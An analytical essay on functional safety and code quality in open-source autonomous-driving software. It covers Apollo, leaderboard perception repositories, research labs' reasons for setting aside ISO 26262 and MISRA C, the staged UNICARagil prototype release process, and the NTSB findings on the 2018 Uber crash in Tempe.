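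If Apollo 5.0 broke MISRA rules at the rate Hatton's figures imply for commercial C, about 290 violations per 1,000 lines, a check would report roughly 160,000 violations. One engineer would need about 15 years to review them at ten minutes each. This is only a guess at the scale, since Hatton measured C and most of Apollo is C++. The total would also be poor evidence about Apollo's safety, for the same reasons as in the Toyota case.

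Peng and colleagues found 28 trained models in Apollo 5.0, which detect traffic lights, lanes and obstacles and predict the paths of other road users. Ordinary code connects the models and often controls how Apollo uses their results. In traffic-light recognition, a model outputs a probability for each colour and the code selects the highest. If no probability is above the default threshold of 0.5, the code treats the colour as unknown. Apollo also uses earlier results, such as the colour a second ago, to correct a model's output.

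Part 6 applies in full to this connecting code. An assessor would ask which requirement the 0.5 comes from and what the car must do at a junction when the colour is unknown. Apollo 5.0 also had four models for detecting obstacles in camera images, and developers selected one in a configuration file. Changing that setting could invalidate earlier perception tests even if the code stayed the same. Peng and colleagues report an overall lack of adequate tests.

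### Testing and measuring the parts

Part 6 expects a team to test units individually before combining them. Alcón Doganoc (2026) found in a doctoral thesis, *Verification and validation solutions for the safety compliance of autonomous driving frameworks*, that Apollo doesn't easily allow this because its modules are tightly coupled and depend on each other's data. The thesis develops a method for isolating a module, modifying it and reconfiguring it to run alone. Belluardo and colleagues had to do similar work to move Apollo's control component to another operating system. A team may therefore have to restructure Apollo's code before it can write unit tests for it.

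Part 6 also highly recommends measuring time and memory use during integration. In *En-Route*, Alcon, Tabani and colleagues tried to measure both for the perception module of an older version of Apollo. That version ran on ROS (Robot Operating System), a set of open-source libraries and tools for robotics.

The researchers ran the Apollo module under nvprof, NVIDIA's tool for measuring GPU programs, and it made no progress in 24 hours. They added messages to the code to find where it stopped, but not even the earliest one appeared. Two small test programs that launched GPU work from several threads, one of them through ROS, ran normally under nvprof. The researchers suspected that closed-source libraries loaded by Apollo caused the problem, but had no way to confirm this.

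The module ran only when nvprof was set not to measure from the start. The sections to measure then had to be found by hand, which was difficult because Apollo launched its GPU work through many layers of a modified neural-network framework. nvprof also could not measure how much GPU memory the code used.

Alcon and colleagues eventually found ways to time individual parts of the module and break down its memory use, but even these first measurements took a research project. Their difficulties are evidence that measurements were missing, and don't show that the perception module was too slow. Still, a team can't show that software meets its deadlines until it can measure how long the software takes to run.

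Apollo has since replaced ROS with its own message system, Cyber RT. Autoware uses ROS 2, the successor to ROS. Apex.AI sells a certified fork of ROS 2. In *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms*, Jung, Paek and Kong (2025) compared the two stacks' message systems on a desktop processor. Autoware's took about 38 milliseconds to deliver data the size of a high-end sensor's output, while Cyber RT took less than 2 microseconds.

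Cyber RT is faster because one component writes the data into shared memory and another reads it there. Autoware's system splits the data into packets, sends them and reassembles them. But without proper synchronisation, a Cyber RT component may read corrupt data if another is writing to the shared memory at the same time. A team using Cyber RT therefore has more to prove about freedom from interference. The 38 milliseconds it saves still matter, because Apollo's planner is supposed to react to an emergency within 100 milliseconds.

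### Reconstructing the missing evidence

Outsiders studying Apollo have had to work backwards through the V-model, from the code to the architecture. *Technical Report* listed the components of version 7.0 by manually searching the code for every implementation of a particular class. It had to combine information from configuration files, C++ code and libraries to work out which components exchanged data.

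Baidu may have better design documents internally, so readers can't judge the company's evidence from the public code alone. But a university or start-up that downloads Apollo doesn't get those documents, and would have to write its own before an assessor could review the design.

Alcón Doganoc reconstructed the "dynamic views", a document that ISO 26262 expects in a software architecture. A list of components shows that perception sends objects to planning. A dynamic view also shows the order in which they interact, so a reviewer can ask what happens if the radar data arrives late. The dynamic view links safety requirements to the code that implements them and to the tests that check that code.

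For Apollo, these views didn't show which parts of the program run at the same time, which matters because parallel tasks compete for the processor and memory. The thesis therefore adds "execution views", based on recordings of the running program. It also identifies the software architecture as a key source of Apollo's unpredictable behaviour, because the architecture adds variation of its own and amplifies variation from the algorithms and hardware.

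The usual timing measure, the worst-case execution time of each component, can miss such effects. Suppose perception and planning each start every 100 milliseconds, and perception takes at most 80 milliseconds and planning at most 50. If a pedestrian steps out just after the camera has taken an image, up to 100 milliseconds pass before the next one. Perception then takes up to 80. If its result arrives just after planning has started, up to another 100 pass before planning starts again, and planning takes up to 50. The total can reach 330 milliseconds, although both components stay within their limits. At 72 km/h, the car travels 6.6 metres in that time. Alcón Doganoc proposes measuring this maximum reaction time as well.

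In *Safety of Perception Systems for Automated Driving*, Kochanthara, Singh and colleagues (2024) assessed Apollo 7.0's perception system for use on a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway. They reconstructed the earlier steps of the process, from the hazard analysis to the requirements. After describing the road, they carried out a HARA and set safety goals. They derived requirements for the perception components using fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes, and then looked for a decision in Apollo's design that met each requirement. They set out these steps in their published data, *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022).

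One study derived 58 requirements and found that 38 were met, including all those for traditional software. The other 20 all concerned machine learning, where most requirements were not met.

Apollo is the best evidence that missing documents and a bad design are different problems. Its engineers had made suitable design decisions for every requirement on the traditional software, whether or not they had derived those requirements from hazards. An outside team could reconstruct the safety argument for that software. For the 20 requirements on machine learning, the team would also have to change the design.

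However, the assessment covers only the design. If a design includes a check for outdated sensor data but a programmer implements it wrongly, this method would still count the requirement as met. A short stretch of highway also lacks many of the situations that a robotaxi encounters in a city.

### Perception code from the leaderboards

Apollo is a large company project, but much perception research appears as a small code repository that accompanies a score on a public leaderboard. In November 2025, Camara and colleagues collected the models from the 3D object detection leaderboards of KITTI and nuScenes, two datasets of recorded drives. Of the 719 entries, 421 had no link to code. The researchers then removed dead links, duplicates, variants of the same model and repositories without Python code, which left 178 repositories with a median size of 14,000 lines.

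In the study, a repository counted as production-ready if it passed two automatic checks. Pylint, which looks for mistakes in Python code, had to find no critical errors, which prevent the program from running or crash it. Bandit, which looks for security problems, had to find no high-severity issues. Only 13 repositories, or 7.3%, passed both.

About 161 repositories were excluded for having at least one critical error, and 92 for having a high-severity security issue. The criterion is harder for large projects to meet, because a single error anywhere means failure. Ten of the 13 repositories that met it were smaller than the median.

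Some of the failures are probably false alarms. Pylint can report an import error, which the study counts as critical, when a library is missing from the computer that runs the check. Bandit reported the words "predicted" and "train" as possible passwords in a few repositories, but at low severity, so these reports didn't affect the 7.3%. Research repositories contain scripts for preparing data and training models, and errors in those scripts would never reach a car directly.

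But passing requires far less than Part 6 does. A repository could pass without tests, written requirements or any limit on its memory use. MISRA C doesn't apply to this code because the code is in Python. A team couldn't simply translate the rules to Python either, because Python programs constantly allocate memory and normally determine variable types only at run time. A production team would probably rewrite the inference code in C++ and use the repository mainly as a description of the method.

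One of the less severe warnings may be the most relevant to functional safety. In 69 repositories, Bandit found code that catches an error and then ignores it. Camara and colleagues give this example, slightly shortened here:

```python
try:
    model.load_state_dict(checkpoint)
except:
    pass
```

In one error-handling pattern, a driving program that can't load its object detector's trained weights carries on without them. The detector may then run with its random initial weights and still send a list of objects to the planner. Bandit, a security checker for Python code, rates this pattern as low severity, so a repository that contains it can still count as production-ready. A programmer can add an error report in a minute, but someone also has to decide what a moving car should do when its detector fails to restart after a reset, and that decision needs a hazard analysis.

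The most common security issue, found in 144 repositories, is loading trained weights in a way that can also run code hidden in the file. Researchers often share such files, so an attacker could use one to make a detector miss certain objects. This risk falls mainly under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, and the software may work correctly until someone supplies a malicious file.

A team choosing code to build on can't rely on its popularity. Camara and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.04) between a repository's number of GitHub stars and its number of errors. Continuous integration looks like a better sign of quality. Only 7.3% of the repositories used it, and their code was on average easier to maintain, according to a standard index. But these projects also had far more contributors, an average of 34 compared with 2. Among teams of similar size, the difference in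 maintainability remained but was no longer statistically significant, so it isn't clear that continuous integration caused it.

### Weaknesses that survive from release to release

*Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked CodeQL warnings through 20 releases of Apollo, Autoware and AirSim. CodeQL is a static analysis tool that can follow data from one function to another. All three projects are mostly C++, though AirSim is a simulator rather than a driving stack. Integer overflow accounted for 59.6% of the weaknesses CodeQL found, and poor input checking for 16.1%. The weaknesses were concentrated in perception-related modules and often lasted more than six months.

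An overflow occurs when a result is too large for its type. Suppose a program converts seconds to nanoseconds:

```c
int64_t nanoseconds = seconds * 1000000000;
```

If `seconds` is a 32-bit integer, the compiler does the multiplication in 32 bits, even though the result has 64. The largest possible 32-bit value is about 2.1 billion, so the calculation works for 2 seconds but overflows for 3. MISRA C:2012 Rule 10.6, a required rule, forbids storing the result of such a calculation in a wider type, so a MISRA checker would report this line before anyone drove the car.

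The checker would report the line even if `seconds` could only be 0 or 1. The percentages from Cheng and colleagues likewise show what kinds of weakness the tool reports. They don't show how many of those weaknesses could make a car behave incorrectly, or whether driving stacks are worse than other C++ programs of the same size.

It is also unclear why many weaknesses last so long. Developers may not have known about them, which would be a good reason to run such a tool on every change, or may have left them alone because the weaknesses never caused trouble. Faults that visibly disrupt driving are likely to be fixed sooner, so the weaknesses that survive several releases may well be the less harmful ones, or those that only an unusual input triggers.

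To find out whether the weaknesses mattered in practice, Cheng and colleagues reported some of them to the projects on GitHub and followed the developers' responses. They conclude that the severity of a weakness is directly linked to its effect on the driving system. This follow-up is better evidence of actual faults than a count of warnings, but it covers only the weaknesses they selected.

Static analysis would also miss some serious faults altogether, such as code that treats a traffic light of unknown colour as green.

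## Why research teams set the standards aside, and whether the reasons hold

Some research teams deliberately do not follow the standards. In *Design Criteria to Architect Continuous Experimentation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Giaimo and Berger (2017) describe the software of Revere, a vehicle laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. They write that MISRA's guidelines and ISO 26262 were "thus set aside" because it was a research project that did not target commercial applications. They call the software well suited to research but not ready for real-life use, and they tested it at AstaZero, a private proving ground, instead of on public roads.

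### What the Gothenburg laboratory kept

Revere had a Volvo SUV, a Volvo truck and several miniature vehicles, and wanted one family of software for all of them. Giaimo and Berger designed it for continuous experimentation, in which developers install a small change on vehicles already in use, measure the effect and decide what to try next. They note that a popular search engine runs about 250 similar experiments a day.

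The laboratory packaged its software with Docker, which stores programs in an "image" together with everything they need to run. The bottom layer of images scheduled tasks and passed messages, the next contained the interfaces to cameras, laser scanners and GPS, and the third contained reusable logic such as coordinate conversion. Code for a particular vehicle or project went on top. After a change, the team rebuilt only the affected layer, and a server integrated and tested the new code. The image for the vehicle contained only the finished programs and their dependencies. An operator could start a scenario such as autonomous parking with one command, using a file that listed the programs, versions and settings.

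This let the team tell exactly which software each scenario used, which is part of what ISO 26262 requires under configuration management. Giaimo and Berger also kept unit tests, static analysis and simulation.

Giaimo and Berger also listed safety as a requirement, but they left it mostly to each vehicle's driving logic. If an experiment went wrong, a person could return the vehicle to manual control by pressing an emergency button, which they call a last resort. An automatic mechanism for stopping unsafe experiments existed only in theory.

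### What other laboratories have written

Kessler, Bernhard and colleagues (*Bridging the Gap between Open Source Software and Vehicle Hardware*, 2019) write that functional safety is "commonly neglected with research vehicles", although watchdogs and sanity checks usually handle errors. They had installed Apollo in a Volkswagen Passat at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, and compared their car with earlier ones. VaMP, from 1994, had no functional safety provisions. Of two cars built for a 2007 driverless-car race, Junior had a watchdog and Boss had an error-recovery function. Only RACE, from 2015, had a platform that supported ASIL D.

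RACE also had a prototype brake actuator and electronic steering with no mechanical backup, and it was not permitted on public roads in Germany. The Passat kept its production steering and brakes, always had a safety driver, and was meant for real traffic. So the car with the strictest software platform was less useful for testing driving algorithms than a well-engineered production car with an ordinary research stack.

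Recent papers are less blunt. Sagmeister, Hoffmann and colleagues, who develop racing software at the Technical University of Munich, write in *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) that many academic algorithms "were not designed with real-time adherence in mind". Heinrich, Zipfl and colleagues explain in *CoCar NextGen* (2024) that they put a general-purpose Linux server in their test car to avoid adapting their software to specialised hardware.

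The closest recent equivalent to the Gothenburg statement is in Loba, Graubohm and Maurer's *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024). They led the release process for four prototypes in UNICARagil, a German research project. They followed ISO 26262's hazard analysis but left out its prescribed methods for handling software faults and its limits on hardware failure rates, because they could not assume production-grade components.

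All these laboratories are in Germany or Sweden, and all thought about the subject enough to write about it. A team that never considered ISO 26262 would have little reason to mention it, so the published reasons are probably better than average.

### "The standard covers only series production"

Giaimo and Berger give this reason, and they interpret the standard's scope correctly. A laboratory that builds a single car and does not sell it can ignore ISO 26262 without violating it.

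Research teams also face less legal pressure to follow the standards. Schildbach explained in 2018 that a German manufacturer could escape liability for a defect by proving that nobody could have detected it with the technology of the time. ISO 26262 more or less defines that state of technology for functional safety, so carmakers have a strong interest in following it. A laboratory without a product has much less use for this defence.

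But a vehicle outside the scope can still be dangerous. The UNICARagil prototypes were entirely new vehicles, so no carmaker had done the safety work on their brakes and steering. In May 2023 they drove without drivers at a public demonstration on a test track, three of them with passengers. Loba and colleagues used ISO 26262 for the hazard analysis although nothing required it, and an independent certification agency reviewed their work. The scope clause is a good reason not to seek certification, but it doesn't justify skipping a hazard analysis.

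### "We don't know the requirements yet"

A research team may not know which planner it will use in six months or what that planner will be able to do. Traceability depends on written requirements, and a team can only guess at the requirements for software it hasn't invented. Loba and colleagues accept this argument and consider a sequential V-model unsuitable for automated prototypes because, in their view, it assumes that system-wide requirements are known at the outset and that no feedback is necessary.

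They still had the team work from requirements. Their safety engineers began with a rough description of the vehicles' uses and surroundings, listed the hazards and wrote a preliminary safety concept. Developers built their components from that first set of requirements while the safety engineers refined it. The safety engineers then compared each component's documentation with the newer requirements and sent it back if the two didn't match.

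This works because safety requirements are often easier to write than functional ones. A team may not yet know how its planner will choose a gap in traffic, but it already knows that the car must not leave the test area and must stop if the planner crashes. These requirements will still apply if the team replaces the planner.

The order of the work need not be perfect either. *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* (2025) describes the design of aFAS, the unmanned vehicle for protecting motorway roadworks whose hazard analysis Stolte and colleagues published. According to the paper, the team meant to derive requirements that didn't depend on a particular solution, but earlier decisions about the control units influenced them anyway. The team still produced a functional safety concept that covered the vehicle's components.

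### "Compliance costs more than our budget"

For the public demonstration, the UNICARagil release documents came to about 700 pages per prototype. At an hour a page, one person would need about five months to produce one set. The four prototypes shared many components, so the total was probably less than four times that, but it would still overwhelm three doctoral students. Loba and colleagues admit that the documentation burdened developers, and that demanding too much too early delays the testing of new functions. The documents still did not meet ISO 26262, because the project had left out the standard's method tables.

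A small laboratory may lack the resources for full compliance but still be able to do some of the work. The aFAS team had limited project resources, yet it wrote a safety concept and then demonstrated its vehicle with nobody aboard. Loba and colleagues report that the documentation revealed deficits before they could lead to hazardous behaviour, and showed that developers from different fields meant different things by "safety". This is the team's own account, with no comparison to a similar project that skipped the documents.

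Compliant code may be getting easier to write. *Generation and Verification* (2026) evaluates an AI assistant for automotive C and C++ by comparing its code with human production code on 822 functions. The automatic scoring relied on simple pattern matching, so the paper still calls for established analysis tools in production. But easier coding would not have shortened the UNICARagil documents much, because they mainly cover hazards, requirements, fallback mechanisms, known limitations and tests.

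### "Our software depends on components that nobody has qualified"

Salako and Muhammad also point out that teams must justify the pre-existing software they use. In a research stack, this includes Linux, ROS, Python, the GPU libraries and everything these load. Sagmeister and colleagues call ROS 2 a de facto standard in automated-driving research, so a laboratory that stopped using it would lose easy access to other groups' code.

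On the Open Robotics forum, user ln879044 asked how to get ROS through automotive safety certification. Someone replied that ordinary ROS 2 has no such certification and probably never will without a lot of work. The workarounds they mentioned were to switch to a proprietary certified version, or to keep ROS out of the safety-critical paths and make other software responsible for safety.

Some laboratories already run motion control on real-time hardware. Kessler and colleagues replaced Apollo's controller with their own, ran it on a separate real-time computer, and found that the system became more stable. Heinrich and colleagues wanted a single general-purpose computer for everything else, but gave motion control a real-time unit to make it more robust.

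In *ZeloS*, Bohn, Siebenrock and colleagues (2025) put the safety functions of a 69-kilogram research vehicle close to the motors. If commands stop arriving, each drive module stops by itself, and a separate circuit can cut the torque. Researchers can then replace the higher-level ROS modules without interfering with these functions.

Running the controller on a real-time computer does not make it compliant with Part 6 of ISO 26262, and the controller will accurately follow a bad path from an unqualified planner. Unqualified libraries are a reason to leave the perception and planning software uncertified, but a team can still write a few hundred lines of careful C between that software and the actuators.

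### "Every change would void the evidence"

Schildbach notes that, strictly speaking, a team can't change the system at all during its validation tests. This conflicts with continuous experimentation, whose purpose is to change the software often. If a laboratory installs a new version every day and its tests take a month, it never has a valid result for the version in the car.

Even well-documented projects have not solved this. Loba and colleagues list questions that remained open after UNICARagil, including when a team can reuse a released component, which events should prompt it to re-examine an existing release, and which tests to repeat after a modification. A team could therefore have 700 pages of evidence and still not know which pages no longer apply after it introduces a new planner.

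The argument is weaker if the team separates the parts that change often from the parts that protect people. Suppose a laboratory changes its planner 200 times a year and its emergency-stop code twice. It can repeat the full set of emergency-stop tests after those two changes and run a short regression test after each planner change. It must also check whether a planner change affects the emergency stop indirectly. If the new planner drives at 50 km/h and the team tested the stop at 30 km/h, the old braking distances no longer apply, even though the emergency-stop code has not changed.

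Good records also limit the loss. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis*, describe how several teams share Hongqi electric cars that run Apollo. They define each test run as a unit

*U* = ⟨*v*, *s*, *c*, *x*, *d*, *t*, *e*⟩,

where *v* is the condition of the vehicle, *s* the software state, *c* the configuration, *x* the section of the scenario, *d* the recorded data, *t* the time and *e* the review notes. If a later team changes only the configuration, it can find the runs that used the old one and replay them. Their evidence for the benefits is preliminary, and replay has a limit: once the new software would have steered differently, the recording no longer shows what the car's sensors would have seen.

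### "Nobody rewards us for code quality"

Camara and colleagues point out that the leaderboards rank perception models by detection accuracy and do not assess their code. A doctoral student who spends three months on tests and error handling will not rise in the rankings for it.

Much research never reaches the stage where code quality would matter to the result. Sagmeister and colleagues cite a review of 111 papers on motion planning and control for automated racing, in which only 44% of the methods had run in a complete driving stack and 15% on a full-size vehicle. They suspect the shares are lower for research on public-road driving, because racing competitions often provide a real car. Integration is also a lot of work. In one of their own open-source vehicle models, about half the code only connects the algorithm to the rest of the software.

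This reason explains researchers' behaviour well but does not justify it once a vehicle is moving. It also stops being true when the result depends on the vehicle working. The Munich racing team has little track time and loses some of it to repairs after a crash, so its software includes watchdogs, stored emergency paths and a separate process that can apply the brakes.

One of its tests in Abu Dhabi shows that such a team can still miss an error. The driver software for the satellite positioning and motion sensors crashed, and the car could no longer determine its position. The software was supposed to request full braking in the next 20-millisecond cycle, but a programming error delayed the request by one cycle. The car still braked, but at 75 metres per second, the speed for which the team designed its system, it would travel another 1.5 metres during that delay. A fault-injection test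 with a time limit, which Part 6 recommends, could have revealed the error in the workshop by crashing the same driver software on purpose.

### Four separate decisions

A team that says it has set ISO 26262 and MISRA C aside may mean any of four things, which differ greatly in cost. The costs below are rough estimates.

| What the team sets aside | What it involves | Cost for a small team | What the team can keep |
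|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | An independent assessor confirms that the product meets the standard | Very high, because it requires most of the rest | An outside review of the safety concept |
| Process | Plans, traceable requirements, documented reviews and control of changes | High, and it grows with every component | Version records for every run, and traceable requirements for functions that stop or limit the vehicle |
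| Coding rules | MISRA checks, corrections and deviations | Low for a small new program, high for an existing stack | MISRA checks on the code that limits commands |
| Safety analysis | A list of hazards, their ratings, and requirements that deal with them | Weeks of work for one vehicle in a limited area | All of it, for the planned tests |

Giaimo and Berger set aside certification, the ISO process and the MISRA rules, but kept general good practice in coding and testing. Loba and colleagues instead kept the safety analysis and much of the process, and dropped the prescribed methods.

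They introduced Research Safety Integrity Levels to rate hazards. An engineer determines the ASIL in the usual way, then converts it to a number, from 0 for QM and 1 for ASIL A up to 4 for ASIL D. The level shows which hazards the developers should deal with first. For any hazard at level 1 or above, the team must define, implement and test a suitable measure, but it can choose the measure. The new name also prevents anyone from mistaking a prototype's level 4 for evidence that its software meets ASIL D.

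openpilot, with its strict coding rules for the safety code only, is an example of a third combination. According to comma's *Safety* page, the company based its safety requirements on a hazard analysis and a study of how components could fail, and it tests each release in simulation, on the hardware and in a car.

The four partly depend on one another. *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (2021) states that MISRA C is meant for use within a documented software development process. A team without such a process can still run a MISRA checker and correct what it finds, but can't claim compliance. In practice, coding rules also depend on the safety analysis, because a team that wants to apply strict rules only to safety-relevant code must first decide which code that is.

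A small team should therefore start with the safety analysis. If four people add a computer to a production car and test it at low speed in a closed area, they can list the hazards in a few meetings and write a page on each serious one. They can also choose a base car that saves them work. In *EDGAR*, Karle, Betz and colleagues (2023) picked a Volkswagen van partly because its driver-assistance functions came with safety-certified interfaces to the actuators, which their own software could use as a fallback. None of the six reasons is a good argument against doing this much.

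### Do the results carry over to compliant software?

Research teams often assume that a company can make a successful algorithm compliant later. According to Camara and colleagues, developers often have to rewrite the code from scratch for production use. The published result may no longer hold, depending on what the rewrite changes.

Some results from a research prototype still hold when its code is rewritten. A detector that finds 92% of pedestrians in a set of recorded images will also find 92% when carefully rewritten in C++, if the weights and arithmetic stay the same. A proof that a control method is stable doesn't depend on the programming language, as long as the real system meets the proof's assumptions.

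Results that depend on computing time or memory are less certain to hold in a production car. Heinrich and colleagues' server can run 128 threads at once and has 768 gigabytes of memory and three large GPUs. The equipment added to the car draws 2.3 kilowatts when all its components are under full load. This is reasonable for a platform that has to serve every project for years, but a method that needs such a computer has not been shown to work on the smaller one in a production car.

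Suppose a planner on a research server compares 200 paths per cycle, combining 20 sideways positions with 10 speed profiles. The positions are spread evenly over four metres, about 21 centimetres apart. On the production computer, the guaranteed time is enough for only 50 paths, or 10 positions with 5 speed profiles, and the spacing grows to about 44 centimetres. If the safe positions between a parked van and a cyclist cover a strip 30 centimetres wide, the research planner always finds one, but the production planner may find none and wait behind the cyclist. The production planner is therefore noticeably worse at driving through a city, even though it implements the same published method.

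Memory limits can have a similar effect. A planner with room for a fixed number of road users has to ignore some of them in a dense crowd, while the research version could keep adding them to its list. Production software also has to handle degraded or missing inputs. Sagmeister and colleagues report that researchers rarely evaluate their algorithms under these conditions, so a production team has to add behaviour that the original experiments never covered.

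The difference is sometimes small. In a test with the Munich race car, the interval between control messages stayed within 0.57 milliseconds of its target, even though the software ran on ROS 2. The team had reserved processor cores for critical tasks and limited message queues to the latest message. One test session can't establish an upper limit on the delay, but it suggests that the timing of ordinary research software can be regular enough for its driving results to be meaningful.

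Researchers can make their results easier to transfer without following either standard. Along with accuracy, they can report the longest running time, the peak memory use and the computer used, then repeat the experiment with less time, less memory and a less powerful computer. Karle and colleagues' van carries computers with two different types of processor, which makes such comparisons practical. Sagmeister and colleagues keep each algorithm strictly separate from the code that connects it to ROS 2. A company adopting an algorithm can replace the ROS 2 code and test the algorithm by itself, but may still have to remove memory allocation from the algorithm and then repeat the driving experiments.

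## What protects people when a prototype is tested

Research teams that set ISO 26262 and MISRA C aside usually expect their software to fail, so they limit the test to keep a failure from hurting anyone. Giaimo and Berger stayed off public roads for this reason. This is sensible, but the safety argument then depends on the limits, and the team has to examine them as critically as an assessor would have examined the code.

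### Six limits and what they depend on

| Limit | Failure it covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Closed track | Any mistake that would hurt the public | Fences and staff that keep people out; it does not protect the crew or guests |
| Low speed | Late or wrong decisions, because people have more time to react and a crash is milder | Something outside the driving stack that enforces the limit |
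| Safety driver | Mistakes that a person can see in time | A driver who is watching |
| Override of the actuators | Wrong steering or braking commands | Brakes and steering that still obey the driver |
| Remote stop | Mistakes when nobody sits at the controls | A watching marshal, a working radio link and a place where stopping is safe |
| Unmodified production base vehicle | Faults in the brakes and steering, and missed obstacles if the car's own emergency braking stays on | Added equipment that doesn't interfere with these systems |

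Low speed is probably the most reliable of these protections. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 m/s², a car stops in about 6 metres from 15 km/h and in about 51 metres from 70 km/h. But if the only speed limit is a number in the planner's configuration file, a single planner bug can both disable the limit and cause a crash.

The safety driver, the override and the remote stop all depend on a person noticing that something is wrong. An override doesn't help if the driver is looking at a phone. For mistakes that only a person can catch, the three measures together may therefore provide only one layer of protection.

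According to Loba and colleagues, publications on prototype demonstrations mainly describe such measures, with human control as the central one. They say little about how anyone decided the measures were enough. UNICARagil, the German project with four new vehicles, tried to make that decision systematically.

### UNICARagil: releasing a vehicle in five stages

In the UNICARagil shuttle, taxi, family car and delivery vehicle, even the brakes were prototypes, so a safety driver could not rely on them as in a production car. The team therefore extended the permitted operation in small steps:

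| Stage | Who drives | Permitted operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person | Test sites, at up to about 5 km/h |
| 2 | A person | Test sites |
| 3 | The software, with a safety driver as fallback | Tests of driving functions in a controlled environment |
| 4 | The software | Rehearsals of the demonstration without guests |
| 5 | The software | Public demonstration on a test track |

Before any automated driving is tested, the first two stages check whether the vehicle responds to a human's commands. The safety driver in stage 3 depends on this.

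Early in development, the team agreed which documents a vehicle would need for each stage. If a release was late, everyone could see which document was missing. The safety engineers supplied the documents on the whole vehicle, most of which correspond to ISO 26262 work products: a safety plan, an item definition, a hazard analysis, functional and technical safety concepts, and a safety case. They added operating instructions with routes, roles and procedures for incidents.

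The developers supplied a release for each component that the stage required. Automated operation needed releases for components including perception, behaviour planning and motion control. The family car also needed one for its boarding lift, because the lift could injure someone while the car was parked.

A committee then read the documents, considered the state of the vehicle and decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It also had a recommendation from an outside certification agency, whose staff had accompanied tests and reviewed the safety analyses. Loba and colleagues warn against treating such a recommendation as sufficient, because a committee that already wants to proceed may read it as confirmation. They also point out that there is no agreed limit on the risk a prototype may pose, so the committee had no outside threshold to apply.

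ISO 26262 and the SOTIF standard guided the hazard analysis. The engineers combined typical driving and boarding situations with possible component malfunctions and rated the results. The agency found that the analyses followed the standards adequately, although the project as a whole did not comply with ISO 26262.

Redundant components and fallback strategies covered part of that gap, and the way the event was organised covered the rest. The team controlled what other traffic the vehicles could meet and kept outsiders away from their paths. Track marshals could stop a vehicle immediately by radio, which Loba and colleagues call essential. At 30 km/h, a vehicle travels about 8 metres for every second a marshal takes to react, so the clear space around the route mattered as much as the radio stop.

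The project was researching a function called "safe halt", meant to bring a vehicle to a safe stop. Because the function was experimental, the team did not count it as protection. The safety engineers treated it as a possible cause of dangerous behaviour, which could require further safety measures. Other laboratories would do well to copy this rule, because an emergency planner that is still being developed can't be relied on to make testing safe.

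The demonstration in May 2023 shows that a large research consortium can carry out such a process. It provides much less evidence about how safe the vehicles were, because four vehicles on a controlled track at one event accumulate very little driving.

### The Uber crash of March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a production Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving system. It was driving itself at about 70 km/h with one safety driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own records:

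| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
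| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |

The driver took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had steadily classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

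Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay applied when avoiding a crash would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but the system did not warn the driver. If, after the delay, braking within those limits still could not prevent the crash, the system did not brake hard to make it less severe.

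Removing the delay alone would have helped little. Braking was limited to 7 m/s² and could build up by only 5 m/s³, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds were left before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 63 to about 56 km/h. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h.

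The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have done better, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

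#### The driver and the company

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

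The NTSB names the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It also cites research showing that people are very poor at watching automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. So a safety driver gives the least protection when the software rarely fails. This driver had already completed the same route 73 times with the software in control.

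The safety argument can depend heavily on how attentive the driver is. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and an attentive driver misses one in 1,000 of those mistakes. A crash would then happen about once in a million hours. If the driver instead misses a third of the mistakes, a crash would happen about once in 3,000 hours. Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe, which would together drive 3,000 hours in just over a week if each ran ten hours a day.

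Uber had weakened this protection about five months before the crash by removing the second operator from its cars. A new tablet had made it easier to record events, and with one person per car the company could run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road but look away from it to use the tablet. The cars had inward-facing cameras, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash.

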